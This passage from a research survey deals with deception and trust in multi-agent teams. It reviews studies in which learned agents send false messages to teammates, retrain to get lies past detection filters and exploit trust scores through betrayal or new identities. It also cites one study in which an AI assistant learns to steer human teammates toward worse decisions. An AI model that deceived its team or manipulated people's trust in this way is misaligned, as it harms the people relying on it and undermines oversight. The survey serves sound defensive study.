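In the example, the attacker can still make one of the three agents drop out. The other two can then count at most three announcements, including the attacker's, so they drop out in the next round and nobody gets hurt. The attack succeeds only if the final decision comes immediately after the first agent drops out, so the attacker has to guess when the decision will come. With five equally likely lengths, the attacker succeeds at most 20% of the time, and with 20 lengths, at most 5%. The agents therefore need a shared source of random numbers that the attacker can't predict.

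The method guarantees a hunt when at least k + t honest agents see the prey, where k is the number of agents the hunt needs and t is the number of attackers. In a team of 22 where any two agents can do the job, it tolerates ten attackers, while requiring all honest members to agree allows only seven. The advantage depends on k being small. If the hunt needs 12 agents, the method tolerates only five attackers.

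Mao and colleagues trained the agents without attackers, froze their policies, and then trained attackers to do as much harm as possible through messages. The table shows how much of the team's original performance remained.

| Task | Honest agents | Needed at once | Attackers | Mao and colleagues' method | AME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting a prey | 4 | 2 | 1 | 96.1% | 62.4% |
| Hunting a prey | 20 | 4 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
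| Reaching a destination together | 3 | 2 | 1 | 96.7% | 6.3% |
| StarCraft II, enemy that heals | 4 | 3 | 1 | 98.4% | 92.9% |
| StarCraft II, enemy that shoots from afar | 3 | 2 | 1 | 51.5% | did not learn the task |

They suggest that AME sometimes did badly because more than one action could win the vote, which let the attackers tip the result. They wrote their own version of AME for this comparison because the published code was for numerical actions. Their own method's weak result came in a game where waiting for enough partners is dangerous because the enemy fires in the meantime.

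The attackers in these tests controlled only messages, so they could not block the path to the prey or let go of a box they had promised to help lift.

### When a bad agent corrupts what the others learn

In another kind of team, each agent practises the same task in its own copy of the environment, and the agents pool their policy gradients so that they all learn faster. A bad agent can harm the others without ever meeting them during a task, because the gradients it sends change how they all act.

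One bad agent can shift an average by any amount. If four honest agents report that a parameter should change by 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 and a bad one reports −100, the average is −19.2, so the policy gets much worse. The median is 0.9. Real gradients have thousands of components, so Cao and Lai, in *MMPG*, use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported gradients. They prove that learning converges when fewer than half the agents are bad. In a test with five agents, two of which sent reversed or random gradients, ordinary pooling failed but the geometric median version still learned.

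However, their proof assumes that each honest agent's gradient, once scaled up, is close to the whole team's gradient. That is reasonable if all the agents are learning the same task, but in their experiment each agent had to reach its own landmark. When honest agents have different jobs, a median can discard the one update that a specialist needs.

Cao and Lai also assume a trustworthy central computer that combines the gradients. Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues (2024) removed it in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*. Without it, a bad agent can send different gradients to different peers, so honest agents' policies may drift apart. To bring their policies back together, the agents exchange several rounds of messages after each update. The guarantee holds when fewer than half of the agents are bad if there is a central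 computer, but only when fewer than a quarter are bad if there isn't.

In tests on balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft, three of the 13 agents were bad. The protected group learned almost as fast as an unprotected group with no attackers, and faster than one agent alone. In the pole task, attackers that acted at random, as piston 2 did, hardly slowed even the unprotected group. They did far more damage by sending very noisy gradients, or by choosing gradients that cancelled out those of the honest agents.

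None of this would have protected the pistons in the fraudulent-agent experiment, because they didn't pool their updates and piston 2 did its damage through its messages and position.

### When the bad agent is the only way through

Some limits have nothing to do with working out whom to believe. Suppose agents A and B are on one side of a building, C and D are on the other, and radio messages between the two sides must go through X:

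A — B — X — C — D

If A and C can reach each other only through X, a bad X can stop them from communicating. Signatures would prevent X from altering a message unnoticed, but X could still withhold it. Lamport and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee agreement if every message between two loyal generals has to pass through traitors.

More routes help, and how many the team needs depends on whether its messages are signed. The table assumes that one route runs through X and that any others include only honest teammates.

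| Separate routes from A to C | Without signatures | With signatures |
|---|---|---|
| One | C gets nothing or a possible lie | C gets nothing it can use |
| Two | C may get two versions and can't tell which is true | C gets the true message |
| Three | C gets the true message by majority | C gets the true message |

The same reasoning applies to keys and skills. If up to f agents may be bad and one willing agent can open a door, the team needs f + 1 agents with keys. If the agents have to report something the others can't check, such as the code for the door, the team needs 2f + 1 agents who know it, so that the honest ones form a majority.

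When only one agent has the key, detecting that it is bad helps the others only up to the value of their best plan without it. Suppose the room behind the door is worth 10 points and the team could earn 2 elsewhere. If the agent with the key never opens the door, detecting this raises the team's result from 0 to 2, but the team still can't get the 10 points. If that agent opens the door 30% of the time, relying on it earns an average of 3 points, which is more than 2, so the team should keep trying despite knowing the agent is unreliable.

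The other pistons could bypass piston 2 because the ball could travel through the air. Under a low ceiling, piston 3 could not have gotten the ball past piston 2, even if it had ignored all of piston 2's messages.

Designers can look for bottlenecks before they deploy a team. For a team of ten with up to two bad members, they can check, for each of the 45 possible pairs, whether the other eight could still finish the task. The simulation must keep the bad pair in it, because a robot that has stopped cooperating may still block a doorway.

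## What happens when the bad teammate also learns?

Piston 2 was easy to ignore because its messages never contained anything useful. A teammate that learns to deceive can send true messages most of the time and save its lies for when they do the most damage. Suppose an agent gains 1 point by acting on a true report, loses 15 by acting on a false one, and gets nothing if it ignores the report. If 5% of the sender's reports are false, following them all earns an average of 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20 points. Ignoring the sender would earn nothing, so policy-gradient training won't lead the agent to stop listening, even though its average gain is four-fifths lower than it would be with an honest sender.

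The sender's record also looks good. After 95 true reports and five false ones, the beta formula of Jøsang and Ismail gives it a trust score of 96/102, or 0.94. The receiver could do better by learning which situations the sender lies in, but a sender that is still learning can then lie in other situations.

### One selfish member in a team that communicates

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams in three stages:

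1. All the agents learned to maximise the team's total reward. Each turned what it saw into a list of numbers and sent this to the agents within range, which combined the messages they received and chose their actions.
2. The researchers replaced one member with a selfish agent that learned to maximise only its own reward. The other agents' policies stayed frozen. The selfish agent's updates took account of how its messages changed the others' actions, so it could learn to steer them.
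3. The other agents then learned again, with the selfish agent still in the team.

In the coverage task described earlier, six agents moved around a grid and earned a point for entering any cell that nobody had visited. In split coverage, the agents started in the left half of the grid, but only cells in the right half earned points, and a single gap connected the halves. In path planning, 16 agents in a small warehouse each earned a point for every step spent at their own goal. The agents couldn't share a cell or see each other, so they needed messages to stay out of each other's way.

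The table shows the average reward of the cooperative agents.

| Team | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative, with messages | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| All cooperative, without messages | 63.2 | 38.9 | 22.4 |
| One selfish member that can't send messages | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| One selfish member that sends messages | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| The same, after the others learned again | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |

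The selfish agent's messages did more harm than its selfish movements. In path planning, the other agents lost about 1 point each when the selfish agent was silent and 20 when it sent messages. In all three tasks, the cooperative agents did worse with a lying teammate than a team that had never communicated did. Sending messages more than doubled the selfish agent's reward, from 45.5 to 103.7 in coverage, from 27.6 to 90.9 in split coverage and from 17.8 to 37.7 in path planning.

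To check that the messages were false, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct an agent's view from its message. The reconstructions were accurate for the cooperative agents but showed false coverage or a false goal for the selfish one. This could also have meant that the selfish agent had invented its own code, but the receivers still interpreted messages in the old way, and a similar analysis found that they formed wrong beliefs about which cells the team had covered.

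The selfish agent earned nothing for harming the others. It lied because they were competing for the same cells. When Blumenkamp and Prorok divided the grid and gave the agent one half to itself, it did not learn to deceive anyone, even though messages still reached the other half. A designer can therefore remove one motive for lying by giving agents separate resources, although this wouldn't stop an attacker that wants the team to fail.

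When the others learned again, they recovered 71% of their loss in the coverage task, 88% in split coverage and 90% in path planning. The selfish agent ended up with less than it would have earned by staying silent, for example 10.4 instead of 27.6 in split coverage. In split coverage and path planning, the team did clearly better than a team without messages, so its members were still listening to at least some agents.

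This recovery was against a liar that had stopped learning. Piazza and Behzadan, who used the same software for their later test, also kept the selfish agent's policy fixed while the others adapted, and Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together to future work. The recovery may depend on the liar staying fixed. The receivers add up their neighbours' messages without regard to who sent them, so they can't learn to ignore one sender. They can change the code they use for messages, as Piazza and Behzadan's honest agents did, so that lies in the old code no longer mislead them, but a liar that kept learning might learn the new code too.

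### Training liars and defenders against each other

In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021) let both sides adapt. Their bad agent is Byzantine, since it learns to minimize the team's reward. It acts as it did before and changes only its messages, with a penalty if they stray too far from the honest ones. A detector that watches only actions would therefore have little evidence of the attack.

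In one test, three agents hunted prey on a grid, and at least two had to attempt a catch together. Early in the bad agent's training, when its alterations were still random noise, the team's reward hardly changed. After training, the reward fell by 40%, or by 33% in a version with a penalty for failed catches. The researchers stopped training the bad agent once the reward reached a preset level, so more training might have made it more damaging. Success against random messages like piston 2's is therefore weak evidence of success against learned lies.

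Their defence is a filter with two parts. A detector picks out suspicious messages, and a second network tries to restore what the sender would honestly have said. The researchers also trained the second network to leave honest messages unchanged, so a false alarm does less harm than deleting the message would. In a traffic game where cars must cross a junction without colliding, lies cut the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. The hunting team also recovered most of its reward. The defence worked poorly when either part was disabled.

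Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and retrained the liar, which learned to get lies past it. The hunting team's reward fell by about 30%, or 20% in the version with penalties.

A team can protect itself against this by being less predictable, like the agent that plays at random in the matching game. If the team uses a random mixture of filters, the liar can't tailor its lies to any one of them.

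The full method of Xue and colleagues finds such mixtures automatically:

1. It starts with a few liars and a few filters, tries each liar against each filter, and records the team's reward.
2. It calculates a mixture of liars and a mixture of filters such that neither side could do better by changing its own mixture. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.
3. It trains a new liar against the mixture of filters, and a new filter against the mixture of liars.
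4. It adds both to the collection and repeats the process until new ones bring no improvement or it reaches a set number of rounds.

The resulting defence did better than a single filter in all six main comparisons, but not by much. The hunting team scored 41.75 instead of 40.74, or 35.38 instead of 31.91 with penalties. In StarCraft battles where two of the four agents were liars, the team scored 15.86 instead of 15.50 in one scenario and 18.39 instead of 17.03 in another. The mixture also depends on the collection of liars used in training, so a kind of lie that never came up there may still get through.

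Like worst-case training, this method needs many rounds of learning before the team is ready for use. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026), which proposes symbolic messages as an alternative, notes that such robust communication methods typically add stages, so training and deployment require more resources.

### Are learned messages easier to corrupt?

Nobody designed learned codes to withstand tampering, so they might be fragile. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, presented at the AAMAS 2026 conference, Standen, Kim and Szabo compared teams that shared raw observations with teams that used a learned code called RIAL. The attacker was an outsider, not a lying teammate, and altered messages on their way to one agent. It had full knowledge of the system and could choose which agent to mislead, which messages to alter and when.

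The learned code withstood the attacks much better than raw observations did. In a traffic game with up to 20 cars, teams that shared raw observations averaged 0.14 collisions without an attack and 22 under the worst attack. Teams that used the learned code averaged 0.16 without an attack and at most 0.67 under one. The attacks changed the misled car's action at least 96% of the time with raw observations, but at most 21% of the time with the learned code.

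However, we can infer little about a dishonest teammate from the result. Each learned message was a pair of numbers, each 1 or −1, so any two different messages were at least 2 units apart. The attacker could move a message by at most 1 unit, so it could never turn one valid message into another, whereas a lying teammate could send the wrong valid message.

Some attacks helped the teams. In a navigation game, one attack doubled the reward of the team with the learned code, from 0.68 to 1.38. Standen and colleagues take this as a sign that their teams had not learned to play as well as they assumed. The result also means that some of the apparent robustness may come from teams that already made poor use of their messages.

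Attacks aimed at the most vulnerable agents, messages and moments did the most damage in half of the 30 scenarios, where they outperformed earlier attacks by an average of 42%. Tests that corrupt messages at random therefore probably underestimate the risk from both outsiders and teammates.

### Deducing who is on which side

An agent that expects deception can also estimate what a deceiver would have done in the same situation. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepRole, a program that does this in Avalon, a board game about hidden loyalties.

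Three of the five players belong to the Resistance and two are spies. The spies know each other, but most of the Resistance know only their own role. In each round, a player proposes a group of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes publicly on the proposal. If it passes, the group's members secretly choose whether the mission succeeds or fails. Resistance members must choose success, and a single vote for failure makes the mission fail. The players learn how many members voted for failure but not which ones. The Resistance wins after three successful missions, unless the spies then identify Merlin, a Resistance member who knew everyone's role from the start.

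Suppose you are player 1, an ordinary member of the Resistance. There are six possible pairs of spies among the other four players. If players 2 and 3 go on a mission and it fails with one vote against, players 4 and 5 can't both be spies, which leaves five pairs. If a mission by players 1, 2 and 4 then fails in the same way, players 3 and 5 can't be the pair either. Player 2 is in three of the four remaining pairs. If those pairs are equally likely, the probability that player 2 is a spy has risen from 50% to 75%, although you never saw how anyone voted on the missions.

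DeepRole also weights each remaining role assignment by how likely the players would be to make their observed proposals and public votes in those roles. This matters because a spy may let early missions succeed to gain trust. If a spy would do so 80% of the time, each success should lower your suspicion only slightly, from 50% to 44% after one mission and 34% after three. A trust score that only counted good acts would rise much more.

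DeepRole chooses its moves by repeatedly simulating the next stage of the game and shifting probability towards actions that would have worked out better. Neural networks estimate who would win from the end of that stage. It learned entirely by playing against itself, but it did well with people on a public website. When the other four players were human, DeepRole won 60.0% of its games and a fifth human won 48.1%. The difference is only about two standard errors, because DeepRole played 80 such games. When the other four were copies of DeepRole, a fifth copy won 46.9% of the time and a human won 38.8%, based on much larger samples.

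Good deduction doesn't guarantee that the honest side wins. When all five players were DeepRole, the spies won about two-thirds of the games. DeepRole also ignored the chat, so neither false accusations nor true warnings affected it.

In a later paper, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski (2026) analysed what language models said in 1,100 games of Among Us, another game with hidden impostors. The models deceived mostly by being vague or evasive rather than by lying outright, so checking their statements for falsehoods would miss much of the deception. Deception seldom raised the deceivers' chance of winning.

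### How a deceiver can exploit a trust score

Most teams can't calculate every possible role as DeepRole does, so they use simpler trust scores. An agent that knows how the score works can exploit it. *Learning to Lie* (2025) describes an AI assistant that did this in a trivia game with three human teammates. It learned to predict how their trust in each member would change, then used these predictions to steer the group towards worse decisions.

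**Betrayal after good conduct.** *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) showed that an agent with uncertain motives can become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and that it sometimes benefits from later exploiting that reputation. Suppose a deceiver earns 1 point per step while its teammates trust it, and nothing once they stop. With ten steps left, it gains from a betrayal that earns more than 10 points. Betrayal therefore becomes more tempting as the task nears its end or the stakes rise. An agent that expects a long future has more reason to stay honest, and *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) found conditions under which a patient player can secure a high payoff by building a reputation for keeping its word.

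The usual defence is to give recent acts more weight, but this also makes the team distrust honest agents after an accident. Even then, the team can't prevent the first betrayal, which may be the only one the deceiver needs. A team can limit the damage by never relying on a member for more than the team can tolerate losing, but then it can't give its most important jobs to its most capable members.

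**Return under a new identity.** A distrusted agent may be able to leave and come back as a stranger. It gains by this if strangers start with a neutral trust score and its own score is lower. In *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick studied the standard defense, which is to treat newcomers poorly until they have proved themselves. If an agent gains 5 points from a betrayal and loses 1 point for each step of this probation, betraying and starting again is unprofitable when probation lasts more than five steps.

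Most of the loss falls on honest newcomers. If 95 out of 100 newcomers are honest, they lose 570 points in total during a six-step probation. Friedman and Resnick prove that this loss is largely unavoidable in a large population where agents meet at random, can change identity freely and occasionally make mistakes. No other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation. Making identities harder to replace can reduce the loss. The slides for the paper, *Cheap Pseudonyms*, list charging for identities and having agents commit to one as ways to do this. A charge may keep out honest newcomers who can't afford it, and a binding commitment requires someone the whole team trusts to enforce it.

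If agents share their opinions of one another, a liar can damage an honest member's reputation with false accusations. Suppose an agent has seen a peer act well 20 times and never badly, which gives a beta score of 21/22, or 0.95. If three liars each report five bad acts and the agent counts these reports like its own experience, the score drops to 21/37, or 0.57.

One defense is to discount reports from agents with poor scores. If each of these reports counts a fifth as much, the peer's score stays at 0.84. But this also discounts true warnings from newcomers and from honest agents that the liars have already discredited. Another defense is to act only when several members make the same accusation. If there may be up to f liars, requiring f + 1 accusers ensures that at least one is honest. But a bad agent can then cheat up to f honest teammates without consequences if nobody else sees it.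 Even an honest accuser may be mistaken, as Piazza and Behzadan's agents often were.

Defending against one of these tactics can make another easier. A team that drops a member after a single bad report limits the damage from a betrayal, but it also lets a liar get an honest teammate dropped with one false accusation.

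## What happens when defecting pays and agents choose their partners?

A self-interested agent, unlike a broken one, will cooperate if doing so brings it more reward than defecting. Where agents can choose their partners, leaving a defector protects the agent that leaves. It can also make cooperation the more rewarding choice, because a defector loses whatever it would have gained later from the partnership.

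Researchers usually study this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows one agent's payoffs, each with its usual letter.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 (R) | 0 (S) |
| Agent defects | 5 (T) | 1 (P) |

In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the partner does. Two self-interested agents therefore earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3.

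### When does the threat of leaving work?

Suppose a partner cooperates until the agent defects, then leaves for good. Let o be the agent's average payoff per round after that, and let d be its discount factor, so that a point in the next round is worth d points now. Cooperating forever is worth R/(1 − d), and defecting now is worth T + d·o/(1 − d). Multiplying both by 1 − d shows that cooperation pays if R ≥ (1 − d)T + d·o, which gives

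d ≥ (T − R)/(T − o)

With T = 5 and R = 3, the threshold is 0.5 if the dropped agent earns 1 per round afterwards, and 0.67 if it earns 2. If it earns 3, the threshold is 1, so the threat of being dropped does not deter any agent that discounts the future.

The value of o depends on how often other agents cooperate with strangers. If the defector meets a new partner every round and a share q of them cooperate, it earns an average of 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. This average reaches 3 when half the strangers cooperate. Avoidance therefore deters defection less in a trusting population, where a defector easily finds new cooperators.

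If everyone cooperates with strangers, an agent can earn 5 in every round by defecting and then leaving for a new partner. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a population can't be in equilibrium when agents know nothing about a new partner's past. One remedy is to begin each partnership with some rounds of mutual defection, which the literature calls a trust-building phase. The agents build trust by staying together through these rounds.

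With the payoffs above, an agent that defects gains 2 points once, then earns 2 points less in each round of mutual defection with its next partner than it would have earned in the old partnership. A phase of k such rounds therefore deters defection if d + d² + … + dᵏ ≥ 1.

| Rounds before a new partner cooperates | Lowest d at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
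| No limit | 0.50 |

The calculation assumes that partnerships end only when an agent leaves. If some end by chance, honest agents also have to repeat the phase, losing 2 points per round.

The option to leave could therefore help or harm cooperation, since it also lets defectors escape punishment. Graser and colleagues simulated evolving populations of 100, in which successful strategies spread and new ones appeared by mutation. Averaged over a range of payoffs and partnership lengths, cooperation was 42% higher with the option to leave. That figure depends on the range they chose, but cooperation was at least as high with the option as without it for every combination they tried. One reason is that cooperators stay with one another, so fewer of them are available to defectors looking for new partners.

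### Learning whom to play with

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), agents learn both whom to choose and how to play. In each round, each agent sees the others' last moves and picks a partner, who can't refuse. The two then play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting against a cooperator gives a payoff of 4 (T = 4). The agents use Q-learning, and their only reward is their own payoff.

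Agents paired with random partners learned to defect. Agents that could choose their partners also defected at first, and after about 2,500 episodes they had begun to pick partners that had cooperated in their last game and exploit them. After about 5,000 episodes, exploitation fell steeply as agents learned to retaliate, and after 15,000, most games ended in mutual cooperation. Most agents had learned Tit-for-Tat, which here means copying the partner's last move, even if the partner made it against another agent.

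Defecting stopped being advantageous because a cooperator could see the defector's last move and defect in return. Avoidance alone probably wouldn't have been enough, since a defector that others seldom chose could still pick a cooperator in every round.

However, retaliation also hurt the agents that did it. To punish a defector, an agent has to defect, and others who see that as its last move are less likely to pick it. Agents that always cooperated avoided this loss and earned the most, but they relied on the Tit-for-Tat agents to keep defectors in check. This could make cooperation fragile. Graser and colleagues point out that in a fully cooperative population, agents that have lost the ability to retaliate do as well as everyone else, so they can spread by chance, and defectors can then take over.

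Cooperation also depended on exploration, which is how often agents try a random action. With more exploration, agents learned to cooperate sooner but cooperated less in the end. With too little, they had not learned to cooperate even after twice as many episodes.

Many agents can't pick a partner but can leave one. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, tested this weaker form of choice with 20 agents and the payoffs in the first table. An episode has 20 rounds, and either member of a pair can leave before each one. The simulation then pairs the available agents at random.

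Two rules for leaving a partner became common. An agent using Out-for-Tat stays with a partner that cooperated and leaves one that defected, while an agent using Always-Stay never leaves. The agents learned these rules before they learned to cooperate. Leung and Turrini explain that Out-for-Tat is easy to learn because staying with a cooperator is always good and an agent loses nothing by leaving a defector. Mutual cooperation overtook mutual defection after about 20,000 episodes. Nearly 80% of agents cooperated after 100,000 episodes and about 85% after 200,000, mostly by playing Tit-for-Tat or always cooperating. When the researchers imposed Out-for-Tat from the start, cooperation reached a similar level sooner.

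These agents could see a new partner's last move, even if it was against someone else. A defector's next partner could therefore see its latest defection, which reduced what the defector could earn after someone left it. This may be why the agents often cooperated with strangers, despite the apparent need for a trust-building phase.

Agents may also be able to sit out the game. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016) note in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* that in earlier models, this option let cooperators, defectors and abstainers coexist if abstaining had a higher payoff than mutual defection. But their numbers usually kept cycling.

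### How many agents need to see a defection?

*Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) measured how much cooperation depends on seeing what others do. Thirty agents chose their partners freely, but each remembered only the last move it had seen from every other agent. When agents saw only the moves in their own games, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The share rose to just over 40% when both the choosing agent and the chosen one learned from the pairing. When one randomly selected bystander also saw each game, the share rose to over 90%.

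An agent with only its own experience can avoid a defector only after meeting it, so a defector in a large group has many partners that haven't met it yet. With 50 agents and one bystander per game, mutual cooperation fell to about 85%, and a second bystander brought it back above 90%. Bystanders also led agents to vary their partners more. Each agent chose an average of 4.26 different partners per episode, compared with 1.5 when it had only its own experience.

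The bystanders saw the moves for themselves, so false accusations were not a problem here.

### Trust when agents can't choose

Emergent Trust Learning (ETL), the method of Chen and colleagues, is for agents that may be unable to choose their partners or even tell them apart. Trust changes how the agent itself behaves. After each step, the agent updates its trust:

trust ← trust + α·s − β·h + γ·(long-term trust − trust)

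Here s, between 0 and 1, measures how favourable the outcome was, and h measures harm or unfairness. The last term pulls trust towards its smoothed long-term value, and the algorithm keeps the result between −1 and 1.

For example, suppose trust and its long-term value are both 0.5, with α = 0.1, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2. One harmful outcome with h = 1 lowers trust to 0.2. If the next two outcomes are neither good nor bad and the long-term value stays at 0.5, trust rises to 0.26 and then 0.31. After a good history, trust therefore partly recovers from a harm without new evidence.

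Trust also controls how much the agent explores. When trust fluctuates, the exploration rate grows by 10% per step, up to 0.9. When trust is steady, the rate falls by 0.5% per step. High trust in a stable situation makes the agent rely on the actions it has already learned.

Chen and colleagues tested ETL in three settings. In a grid world where harvested patches need time to recover, agents with ETL had fewer conflicts and left more of the resource intact than the same learners without trust, on average over 30 runs.

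The second setting is a tower with four floors and one agent on each. A platform with four units of food starts at the top and moves down, and each agent can eat zero, one or two units. Agents earn a point for each unit they eat and lose a point if they starve. After each round, the simulation randomly assigns the agents to new floors. ETL kept the success rate above 90%, while two standard learning methods never achieved stable cooperation. In another test, every agent had to take two units for the first 200 episodes. The success rate was close to zero during that time but passed 90% after about 3,000 episodes.

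The tower experiment doesn't isolate the effect of trust, because ETL also adds memory and adjusts exploration, whereas the standard methods explored at a fixed rate of 10%. It also doesn't include an agent that stays greedy. If one agent always took two units when it could and the others took one each, the agent on the bottom floor would get nothing whenever the greedy one was above it, and trust couldn't make up for the missing food.

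In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ETL played 500-round games against simple strategies, including two that changed their behaviour partway through. It had the highest success rate, defined as the share of games in which a strategy averaged more than 2.5 points per round. It gradually stopped cooperating with defectors and settled into mutual cooperation with reciprocal opponents. However, no strategy can succeed by this measure against an opponent that always defects, because the highest possible average is 1 point per round. The measure also doesn't distinguish between exploiting an opponent that always cooperates and cooperating with it, since both count as success.

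### Trust models against deceptive opponents

*Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Babashov and Gini, Adaptive and Learning Agents workshop, 2026) compares five trust models by building them into learning agents and playing those agents against 47 established strategies. One of these strategies, Prober, defects once and cooperates twice, then keeps defecting if its opponent cooperated in the second and third rounds. Another, Joss, plays Tit-for-Tat but occasionally defects against a cooperator.

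Each match lasted 25 rounds, so constant mutual cooperation would score 75. The table shows average scores.

| Trust model | All opponents | Probing | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own experience and witness reports | 63.3 | 50.4 | 56.6 |
| Witness reports only | 63.3 | 50.4 | 56.6 |
| Own experience only | 61.4 | 33.2 | 55.3 |
| Beliefs about the opponent's type | 53.6 | 34.8 | 57.4 |
| Adversarial | 45.2 | 46.8 | 49.4 |

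Witness reports seem to help most against probing opponents, plausibly because the reports can warn an agent before its first game. But the overall difference between using reports and using only one's own experience could easily be due to chance. The only statistically significant differences were between the top three models and the adversarial one. The top two models also had the same score in every category, so combining reports with direct experience had no visible benefit over using reports alone.

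The experiment doesn't show whether trust helped, because it has no results for a learner without trust. Babashov and Gini define the adversarial model as an agent that sends false reports but later describe it as a defensive player that tends not to cooperate, so it is unclear what the model represents.

Their payoffs also differ from those of a true Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual defection gives each agent −1, while an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0. Answering defection with defection therefore scores one point less than cooperating, so these payoffs may favour forgiving agents more than the standard ones would.

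### When to take a defector back

Permanent exclusion is the strongest deterrent, but it does great damage if agents make mistakes. The strategy Grudger cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects forever. If two Grudgers each defect by accident in 1% of rounds, there is a 63% chance of at least one accident within 50 rounds. After that, with the payoffs in the first table, they each earn about 1 point per round instead of 3. Soft Grudger, a milder strategy in Babashov and Gini's collection, responds to a defection with four defections and two cooperative moves, then returns to cooperation.

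Temporary exclusion is often enough to deter defection. Suppose d is 0.9 and a defector earns only 1 point per round while others exclude it. Two rounds of exclusion reduce its future payoff by 2 × (0.9 + 0.81), or 3.42 points, which is more than the 2 points it gained by defecting. If others notice only half of all defections, the expected loss falls to 1.71, less than the gain, but a third round of exclusion raises it to 2.44.

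An agent that was betrayed also has to decide whether taking the defector back is in its own interest. Let p be the probability that the defector has reformed, and u the agent's average payoff per round without it. If the defector has reformed, taking it back brings 3 points per round. If not, the agent earns 0 for one round, then leaves again and returns to u. Taking it back pays if

p ≥ u(1 − d)/(3 − d·u)

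With d = 0.9, the agent should take the defector back if the chance of reform is at least 5% when u is 1, 17% when u is 2, and 74% when u is 2.9. Agents with better alternatives can therefore be stricter. The required chance of reform also rises when future rounds matter less. With u = 2, it goes from 17% to 50% when d falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

An agent can learn to keep a partner that defects if a replacement would probably defect too. *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty* (Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, 2024) simulated a network of 1,000 agents with an average of 30 neighbours each. The agents learned when to cut a link, and sometimes copied a more successful neighbour's choice to cooperate or defect. When they could replace links quickly relative to how often they copied one another, nearly all learned Out-for-Tat, which means leaving partners that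 defect and keeping those that cooperate, and cooperation became universal. Where defectors dominated, some agents learned to keep every link because they were unlikely to find a better partner.

Too much exclusion, however, lowered overall cooperation. When the researchers imposed Out-for-Tat and made links change very quickly, some defectors ended up in isolated pairs, where they could not leave their only partner and had no cooperator to copy.

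An experiment with people also suggests that contact with cooperators can help defectors reform. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) trained a program to recommend which links people in groups of 16 should make or break. Cooperating meant paying to benefit everyone a player was linked to. After 15 rounds, 77.7% of players cooperated under the program's recommendations, compared with 61.2% when a fixed rule separated defectors from cooperators and 42.8% when links never changed.

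The program tended to place defectors in small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, and it protected cooperators more as the game went on. But defectors always earned at least as much as cooperators on average, so payoffs alone don't explain why people cooperated. An artificial agent that learned only from its own payoff might have exploited its cooperative neighbours.

A team can also restore trust in stages. *Responding to Sneaky Agents in Multi-agent Domains* (Seymour and Peterson, 2009) studies agents that cooperate when little is at stake and betray their partner when the reward is large. In its game, two agents must open the same door to get a reward, which doubles after each success. A betrayed agent keeps cooperating, but resets the reward before it reaches the level at which its partner betrayed it. A reformed partner can regain full trust by announcing that it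 will open a door before it knows which one is safe, which guarantees it a penalty.

An agent that expects to gain from further cooperation has reason to accept the penalty, but so does one that plans another betrayal, if the penalty is 10 points and the betrayal would gain it 40. Accepting the penalty is therefore good evidence of reform only if the penalty exceeds what the agent could gain by betraying its partner again.

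An excluded agent may have no chance to prove itself if nobody observes it. *Trust or Check?*, by Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), includes a strategy that avoids this problem in a model of users and AI developers. After a set number of defections in a row, the user stops adopting the developer's product but still checks it occasionally. If a check shows that the developer is cooperating, the user returns to Tit-for-Tat. With a 10% chance of checking in each round, the user takes ten rounds on average to notice that a developer has reformed. Checking more often shortens the wait but takes more effort, and checking works only if the user can inspect the product without depending on it.

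## Do teams of language-model agents route around a bad member?

A language-model agent can often check a teammate's work by doing the work itself, which a piston can't. It can also read its teammates' reasons as well as their answers. It usually adapts without new training, through changes in the text it is given, such as a transcript or its notes on earlier tasks. It can therefore treat a teammate differently after a single failure, whereas Fung and colleagues trained their agents for 20,000 episodes. However, an agent that loses its notes also loses the experience recorded in them.

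Agents may not use these abilities well. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear answer, but struggle when they have to treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals.

### Do a teammate's reasons help?

An agent that can see its teammates' reasoning has more to check, but a dishonest teammate can also use that reasoning to mislead it. Zhou, Song and colleagues (*Epistemic Context Learning*, 2026) gave models the answers of four peers to difficult science questions, with and without the peers' reasoning. The models had no record of how the peers had done before. When one peer was strong and the other three were weak but honest, seeing the reasoning raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 42.5% to 82.5%.

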